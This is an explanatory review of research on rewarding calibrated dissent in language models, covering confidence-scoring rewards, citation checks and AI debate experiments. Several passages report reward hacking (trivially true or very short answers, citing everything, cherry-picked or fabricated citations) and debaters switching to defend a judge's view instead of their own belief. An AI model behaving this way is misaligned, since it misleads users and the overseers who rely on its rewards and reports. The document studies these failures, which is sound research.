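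Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed the option to abstain. In their method, RLCR, the model always gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to report is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer it considers most likely.

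For dissent, this is a better arrangement than abstaining. Suppose a model's best answer to some question is an unpopular one, which it considers 40% likely, while it gives the popular answer 30% and divides the rest among several others. Its options have these expected rewards:

| What the model does | Three-value reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0 | Not possible |
| States the unpopular answer with no confidence | −0.20 | Not possible |
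| States it at 40% | Not possible | 0.16 |
| States it at 90% | Not possible | −0.09 |

The three-value reward trains the model to withhold a minority answer that it considers 40% likely to be correct. RLCR trains it to give that answer with 40% confidence and penalizes it for overstating its confidence. If the popular answer were the most likely, at 60%, the model would give that one instead, but the user would still learn that it is far from certain. Reporting only 60% confidence is also a form of dissent if nearly everyone is sure of the popular answer.

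If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier score, giving an answer with a 40% chance of being right and honestly stating 40% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27. Giving an answer the model knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The logarithmic rule works for scoring the probability of a fixed claim, but when a model can choose its claim, the rule can train it to give absurd answers with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues recommend giving the accuracy term more weight than Damani and colleagues did, because a model that is almost never right gains very little from slightly better answers under RLCR.

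Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would sometimes lack information. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. After RLCR, the difference was 3 points, and the model got almost as many questions right (62.1% against 63.0%). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced the difference only to 34 points.

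The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six data sets that the model hadn't trained on, the average difference was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. When such a model states 40% confidence in an answer, the answer might have only a 20% chance of being right.

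Without this training, a model's confidence in its answers can be almost useless for judging whether they are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user gave it. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0 if the answer came from the user but as high as 60% if it was their own. A model like this will contradict users too readily and overstate the strength of its objections.

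Che and colleagues propose nearly the same remedy for collapse. They make the model answer every question in training, score its confidence with a proper scoring rule, and decide only at deployment which answers to withhold. Because the model answers every question, it keeps learning from its answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions on which confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the researchers estimated confidence from the model's hidden state, so they didn't test whether the model could state it in words.

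If the aim is only to decide when to answer, neither approach is clearly better. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR by withholding RLCR's answers whenever its confidence was below the target. At 4 billion parameters, RLEC stayed closer to the requested accuracy, but RLCR scored higher overall (0.235 against 0.214, pooled over the questions). At 30 billion parameters, RLEC did better on both measures. The RLCR model gave its confidence only in multiples of 10%.

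For minority answers, what the user sees matters more. A developer who trains a model to report confidence and then withholds everything below 50% will suppress the 40% answer just as TruthRL does. To preserve it, the developer has to show the user both the answer and its confidence.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 open-ended factual questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The lowest rates on that page are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For models run at maximum effort, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*)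 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model gets 66% of all questions right, as Opus 5.5 did at a slightly lower effort setting, a rate of 50% means it guesses wrongly on half of the remaining 34%, or 17% of all questions. The rate by itself also reveals little about usefulness, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Opus 5.5 came second with 48 despite its much higher rate of guessing. Argon, which guessed least, was not in the top three.

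These numbers don't measure how well a model handles minority answers, because Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by subject, such as law or health, but not by whether most people believe a wrong answer. A model could reach a low rate by abstaining on obscure facts and still confidently repeat every common misconception.

### When the popular answer is false

If a model's training data contains little about an obscure fact, such as a minor painter's birthplace, its answers will tend to vary when it is asked several times, and this variation is a sign that it lacks the information. With a common misconception, this sign is missing because the training data contains the same false claim many times, and the model may repeat it in every answer. A developer who measures confidence by how often the model's answers agree would then find high confidence in the false claim.

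A model's agreement with itself is not a very reliable sign that it is right, even on ordinary exam questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how often models agreed with themselves and how often they were right, across twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was always positive but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed. For a smaller model, nano, the figure was 50%. These errors show that a model can repeat the same mistake, though they needn't be popular misconceptions, since most people have no opinion about graduate-level chemistry.

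*Popular but Wrong* (2025) comes closer to the question. It found that when models fail to recall a fact, they tend to give a better-known name than the correct one, and may do so with high confidence. For example, a model might credit a little-known director's film to a famous director. But the study measured how well known the people and things in the answers were, not how many people believed the answers. A model may guess the famous director even if hardly anyone makes that mistake.

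None of the main training experiments has separate results for questions whose popular answer is false. Wei et al. report that wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% on what they call hallucination-baiting questions, but these are comparisons such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Damani et al. and He et al. break down their results by data set, and Che et al. by how often the model was right. None of the four teams used TruthfulQA, which has been available since 2021 and consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief.

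A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about misconceptions, because they are a small share of most tests. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so its overall calibration looks perfect. If 50 of the questions involve a misconception, it could be right on only 5 of those and on 895 of the other 950. A user checking a popular misconception would then get a wrong answer nine times out of ten, with a stated confidence of 90%.

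A proper scoring rule would penalize this overconfidence in training, as long as the answer key doesn't repeat the misconception. The model would also have to learn to recognize misconceptions it hasn't trained on, for example from how skeptics write about them. Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model as the grader, caution that such graders may favor mainstream views and mark valid minority answers as wrong, which would teach a model to abstain on them or give the popular answer.

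## Does requiring citations keep dissent honest?

Requiring citations stops a model from supporting its dissent with invented sources, as long as someone checks the citations. It does much less to stop a model from citing a real but weak source and leaving out better ones. Current training methods mostly reward claims that some passage supports. They don't score whether the source is reliable or whether the model weighed contrary sources, and several penalize a well-supported answer if it differs from the answer key.

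### Four tests for one claim

Suppose a user writes that coffee can't help anyone lose weight, and the model disagrees and cites a source. If the source is an invented trial, a grader can reject the citation just by finding that the trial doesn't exist. A program can do most of this checking by opening the link or looking up the title in a database.

Suppose instead that the model cites a real web page, which says that green coffee is "known to be useful for weight loss." Green coffee is made from unroasted beans, so the page doesn't quite support a claim about ordinary coffee. An *entailment check*, usually done by a language model, tests whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, and should catch this mismatch. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, separate whether a citation supports a claim from whether the claim is true. Under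 these instructions, a citation that doesn't support the claim fails even if other sources do.

The model could narrow its claim to green coffee, but the page it cites might still be unreliable, for example if its owner sells green coffee. A program can recognize a journal or a government website, but this is a crude measure of quality, and accepting only those sources would exclude good evidence published elsewhere.

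A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, would be a better source. One concluded that caffeine intake "might promote weight, BMI and body fat reduction," which supports a cautious version of the model's claim. The grader still has to look for sources the model didn't cite, such as trials that found no effect, to check whether the model's answer accounts for contrary evidence.

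| Test | What can apply it | Role in current rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A program, for most links | Often built in, because the model gets credit only for documents it received or retrieved |
| It supports the claim | A language model, with errors | Common |
| It is reliable | People, or crude filters | Developers choose the documents, but the reward doesn't score their quality |
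| The model weighed contrary sources | Experts, with effort | Absent, apart from some checks for contradictions |

The web page and the meta-analysis both come from an example in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), a set of health questions with opposing documents. The researchers call the green coffee page the "correct document" because it supports the right answer.

### An early warning about cherry-picking

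When researchers first trained models to cite, they recognized that the models might leave out contrary evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and quoted passages, which people then used to judge its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging the claim unaided, but they warn that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing." They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought."

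DeepMind's GopherCite supported each answer with a single quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that it could cherry-pick too, and that quotations rarely support negative claims. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupations.

Much good dissent is negative, such as the claim that there is no good evidence that sugar makes children hyperactive. A model can cite a review for this claim, but only because someone has written one. When no review exists, a strict citation rule favors whoever makes the positive claim, since they need only one source.

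### How often citations fail

Language models and AI research agents still invent some of their sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so those pages had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent did worst, with 13.3% of its links apparently invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

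This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% in GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors, but when the team opened a sample of these in a real browser, most worked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool badly and kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

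A working link often leads to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports by 14 models, including 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of the 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But how often the page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

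As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% in GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% in Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may somewhat understate the support, because the program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and the grading model counted unclear cases as failures. Still, a reward for the number of working, relevant links would miss the decline, because the links worked and were relevant as often as before.

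Asking for citations can also lead a model to invent them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. A third of the questions asked for sources that didn't exist, so any citation had to be invented. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, to 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations increased it sharply in the trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect.

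One would expect these results if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Naboulsi built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, and it preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive for it was strongest, and it did not. The trained models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Showing that the reward was responsible would require changing it during training and comparing the results.

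### Rewarding answers that fit the evidence

Developers can build some of these checks into the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simple one, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which doesn't require the model to cite anything. A second model compares the whole answer with passages from up to ten web pages. It gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1.

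This training reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. The reductions came mostly from abstaining, which the model now did on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. Its right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 instead of 8.8).

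The reward discourages invention, but it can also discourage dissent. Chen and colleagues found the web pages by searching Google with a reference response, which in their data came from an earlier OpenAI model. If that response contained a popular misconception, the search would tend to find pages that repeat it. A model that corrected the misconception would then earn 0, while one that repeated it or said "I don't know" would earn 1. When the pages contradict each other, any definite answer conflicts with at least one, so under a strict reading of the rule only a vague answer or an abstention earns the reward.

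Chen and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing reward because models exploit rewards that give partial credit. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that the pages supported, Qwen3-8B learned to write trivially true statements and accurate but irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model also learned to exploit the all-or-nothing reward when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. It gave very short answers, which contain little to contradict.

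Models can game rewards for citations in similar ways. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a search model if its cited documents contained every step needed to reach the answer. A model could get the full reward by citing everything it had found, so they also penalized irrelevant citations.

### When a passage supports a wrong answer

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, rewarded both support and correctness. Their models diagnosed heart patients from hospital records or answered bar exam questions, and explained their reasoning. For each passage of evidence, an entailment model calculated

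Δ = P(passage implies the reasoning) − P(passage contradicts it)

so Δ runs from −1 to 1. The reward used only the passage with the largest Δ in either direction, whose value we can call *g*. With the paper's weights, the total reward simplifies to

*r* = *f* + *c* + *g* + 1

where *f* is 1 if the answer has the right format and *c* measures agreement with the reference answer.

After training, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were both wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. The gains were smaller when the team rescored the answers with a different entailment model, but they remained, so the training had not only exploited quirks of the original scoring model.

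However, the remaining errors were harder to catch. By subtraction from the published figures, about 34% of diagnoses before training were wrong but well supported according to the entailment model, compared with about 24% after training. Their share of all errors rose from about 60% to 80%. An entailment check would not catch these errors, and a reader would find a real passage cited for each one.

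Because the reward uses only the strongest passage, a model can also satisfy it easily with selective evidence. Suppose one passage supports a claim with Δ = 0.7, and nine others contradict it with Δ = −0.6. Then *g* is still 0.7, while the average would be −0.47. Tamo and colleagues also reported averages, but even averaging would count ten careless web pages as better evidence than one large trial. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether the evidence is correct.

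### How an answer key punishes correct dissent

Suppose the answer key reflects a mistaken consensus, and a model rejects it with excellent evidence. In the bar exam version of EvidenceRL, the model's answer earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 points out of 4. An answer that matches the key but has no evidence for or against it also earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 points. If the evidence supports the conventional answer even slightly, that answer scores higher than the well-supported dissent.

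Other methods give the key even more power. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed an unusually thorough citation reward for search agents. It splits a question into separate facts and gives credit for a fact only if the agent names everything involved, its cited pages support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The researchers count at most 20 cited links, to stop agents from citing pages in bulk. But the total reward is

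*R* = 0.7*m* + 0.3*ms*

where *m* is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the citation score relative to the best answer in the group. Citations therefore count for nothing unless the answer matches. This improved ordinary searching. The larger of two models, with 30 billion parameters, answered 24.8% of the questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 18.9% when the team rewarded only matching answers.

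Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, gave models five Wikipedia passages per question but did not reward them for citing or following these. An answer earns

2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is the model's confidence, measured by the average probability it assigned to the tokens in its answer. (A separate formula sets the reward for abstaining.) Average calibration error fell by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. In Llama-3-8B, 68.7% of the answers given were right, compared with 64.6% under TruthRL's simpler reward. But if the key is wrong, the most confident correct dissent receives the largest penalty.

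| Method | Matches a wrong key, without support | Contradicts it, with full support | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvidenceRL, bar exam version | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| *Chaining the Evidence* | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| CalibraRL, at 90% confidence | 1.0 | −1.4 | 1 |

Developers still have good reason to use an answer key, since most keys are mostly right. Tamo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward based only on how well the evidence supported its answers. Its reasoning became better supported, but its diagnostic accuracy score barely rose, from 37.0 to 38.7, compared with 54.5 for the combined reward. Rewarding support alone is a poor substitute for rewarding correctness, at least when an entailment model measures support.

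The harm depends on how often the answer key is wrong. For the heart patients, the key came from diagnosis codes in their hospital records, so a model that spotted a condition the doctors had missed would lose points. A developer could use keys only for settled questions and hope the model learns to follow the evidence on other questions too. These experiments don't test whether it would, because they also grade the trained models mainly against reference answers.

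### When sources disagree

Even without a key, a model has to weigh sources that contradict each other, and models do this poorly. *HealthContradict* contains 920 pairs of documents, each pair giving opposite answers to one of 81 yes-or-no health questions. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test with six open-weight models and also measured their confidence. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the six models.

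| Documents the model reads | GPT-4o, accuracy | Six open-weight models, accuracy | Six models, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.15 |
| Correct one only | 97.5% | 91.6% | 0.06 |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.46 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 82.5% | 0.08 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 71.4% | 0.17 |

A single misleading page made the open-weight models wrong more often than right, and they remained far too confident. Reversing the order of the same two documents changed between 11% and 25% of their answers, depending on the model. With the incorrect document first, the six models did slightly worse on average than they would have by always answering "no," which is the right answer for 73.5% of the full set. Whether such a model dissents may therefore depend on which page a search engine lists first.

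Han and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize confidently wrong answers, so that models could abstain instead of giving them. The detector helped considerably when it was trained separately for each row of the table, but using it that way requires knowing which row applies, and outside an experiment nobody tells the model that its only source is wrong. A detector trained across rows did slightly worse than chance when the model had only the incorrect document.

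In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the medical studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, and asked them 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62% right, while the best clinician, working under time pressure, scored just under 75%.

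All the models gave low-quality findings too much weight. In one example, a study found that early HIV treatment raised the risk of a dangerous immune reaction in patients with a fungal infection. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing them knew which treatment each patient had received. But the model answered that the risk was higher. Telling models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

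Models also missed conclusions that no single study supported. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted by rescue breaths, and none found a significant difference in survival. The pooled results showed 21% better survival with continuous compressions. A model answered that there was no difference because each trial had found none. An entailment check would have approved this answer, and might have rejected the correct one because no individual trial supported it.

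DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% of the time when none did. This gap is partly a result of the method, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed, so the second group includes questions where it had misread the studies. Newer models may also do better, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier. But before using one language model to grade how well another has weighed the evidence, a developer should test the grader on questions like these.

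### A real source against stronger evidence

Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a useless treatment, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The probability that at least one found a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model that contradicts the experts who reject this treatment can therefore usually cite a real trial and describe it accurately.

If an effective treatment would show a benefit in 60% of trials, one positive trial multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.60/0.05 = 12, which on its own seems like a strong reason to dissent. But each negative trial multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so three are enough to cancel the positive one, and here there would typically be 19. A citation to the positive trial would pass the checks for existence and support, and the check for reliability too if the trial was well run. A grader would have to know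 about the other trials to see that the dissent was baseless.

Banning weak sources would be a poor solution, because the first evidence for a correct minority view is often a small study. A model should be able to cite such a study as a reason to be somewhat less sure of the consensus. The citation misleads when the model claims more than the study supports, given the rest of the evidence.

A developer could also require the model to cite the best source against its own claim. This would give the grader some contrary evidence to check. But rewarding the model more when its claim looks strong gives it an incentive to choose a weak opposing source, and the grader won't notice unless someone else looks for a better one.

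## Can debate lead a judge to a true claim that the judge doubts?

Debate sometimes leads judges to accept true claims that they doubted, but its main advantage is that it makes judges less likely to abandon true claims they already believe. In two experiments with human judges, people who started out wrong changed their minds about as often after hearing one adviser as after hearing two opponents, but far fewer of those who started out right gave up their answers after hearing two opponents. Nearly all such experiments use claims that experts have settled, so they show judges moving toward expert opinion and seldom test whether debate can lead judges to a true claim that experts reject.

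### How debate works

Debate leaves the search for evidence against a model's claim to an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The game has five steps:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
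4. A judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The verdicts serve as the reward in training, and a trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can assess each one once a debater raises it. The judge doesn't need to hear every argument, because if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument is good evidence about how the others would have gone.

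The proposal depends on the hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to expose one flaw. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even if the liar's other points sound convincing. This rule could be unfair to arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, as arguments for minority views often do. To address this, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

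One test of debate used images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. Given six random pixels from an image, the network named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without this requirement, the honest debater won on 74.4% of the images, because the liar could switch to a different false digit during the game.

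Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Citation requirements likewise make it hard to show that something is absent.

Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies, such as using several judges or training them, but left the severity of the problem as a question for experiments.

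### Two opponents or one adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, a baseline they took from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge can ask it questions, but no opponent replies. This resembles ordinary training on human ratings, in which a rater sees only a model's case for its own answer.

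Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the two methods on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics from 650 candidates to serve as judges. In each session, a judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single copy, and answered again. The models had relevant sources to cite under both methods. The researchers analyzed 448 sessions of each kind.

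| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Skeptics' accuracy rose about 7 points with debate, as much as mainstream judges' did, but it also rose 5 points with consultancy. Skeptics were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). It shrinks to 2 points if one compares gains instead of final accuracy, because skeptics started out slightly more accurate in the debate sessions. The contrast between the two groups of judges is also uncertain, since it was not significant in an analysis that allowed for each person judging several claims (*p* = 0.13).

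The two groups were also almost equally accurate before hearing any arguments. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, which a firm supporter of masks could easily get wrong. A person's general attitude to the pandemic evidently didn't help much in judging such details. The skeptics were therefore not much more likely than the others to doubt the true claims, so the experiment provides less evidence about entrenched disbelief than its design might suggest.

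### Which judges change their minds?

Average accuracy doesn't show whether debate corrects mistaken judges or protects correct ones. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. We can also use the published figures to calculate how often judges switched when they started out right and when they started out wrong. The table includes a later experiment on scientific subjects from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

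| Judges | Right answers abandoned (debate / consultancy) | Wrong answers corrected (debate / consultancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 13% / 36% | 43% / 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptical | 17% / 25% | 46% / 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 11% / 44% | 35% / 41% |

In all three rows, judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about as often with consultancy as with debate. Debate did better overall because fewer judges abandoned right answers.

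Consultants argued for a falsehood half the time, but they were very persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the COVID-19 experiment, they changed the answers of 75% of the judges who had been wrong, compared with 45% in debates. But consultants who argued for a falsehood also persuaded 51% of the judges who had been right, compared with 15% in debates. An opponent therefore makes true claims less persuasive, but reduces the persuasiveness of false ones much more. In debates, judges who were wrong switched to the truth at three times the rate that judges who were right switched away from it. When a consultant disagreed with the judge, the ratio was only one and a half.

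Debate was least effective at correcting judges who were sure of themselves. Judges who gave a wrong answer with a confidence below 40 corrected it in 61.5% of debates, but those with a confidence of 70 or more did so in only 33.3%. The more confident group corrected themselves more often under consultancy (41.9%), though that difference may be due to chance. Debate may therefore be less likely to persuade judges of true claims that most people firmly reject.

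Judges' final confidence was more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Judges who heard a consultant would have scored better, at 0.25, if they had always reported a 50% chance of being right.

### People with a basic fact wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people have weaker opinions about, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant about a basic fact, such as whether there are aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Then they asked about a detail, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up research on them. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

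The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Most of the improvement came from the 45 people who had the basic fact wrong. Before the debate, 20.0% of them chose the true statement about the detail, and afterward 44.4% did. Among people who had the basic fact right, the share rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. This is some of the best evidence that debate can lead doubters to the truth, but more than half of the doubters still chose the false statement. The samples are also small, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own. The 9-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

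Combining several people's judgments seems to help. The researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes after the fact and took a majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

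### Models as judges

A developer who wants to run millions of debates can't pay people to judge them all, so models would have to judge most of them. In the COVID-19 experiment, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate had mixed effects on judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B's, a much smaller model's, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by one.

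The researchers also gave some models a false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so debate slightly reinforced the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These models may have been following instructions rather than weighing arguments, because their prompt told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons.

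When several model judges discussed a debate, a judge with the right answer sometimes abandoned it for the majority's answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct judges switched more often even though they were more confident on average.

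Diverse panels, which drew on five models from three companies, reversed this pattern. In panels of three, outvoted judges who were right switched to the majority's view 18.7% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected themselves 25.8% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The reversal is statistically clear only for the larger panels. The judges in diverse panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the personas caused the reversal.

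### Who will defend the unpopular answer?

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so the true claim always had an advocate. Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. They saw this as an advantage because nobody has to lie. But if the judge firmly believes something false, a model trained to win may defend it, and the judge might then never hear the true answer.

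Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found signs that models choose to defend a judge's view over their own. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion on which four models gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. They described a judge with the opposite leanings and asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own when given no description of the judge.

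More encouragingly, the same study found that when the models argued both sides, all four were more persuasive on the side they believed. This fits the hope that lying is harder, but the questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show that the winners were right. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores arguments one at a time, instead of considering the whole debate, could therefore favor the insincere ones.

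A debater has an advantage when it argues for what it believes, even if the belief is false. If both debaters have absorbed a popular misconception from their training data, the one defending the misconception will have this advantage.

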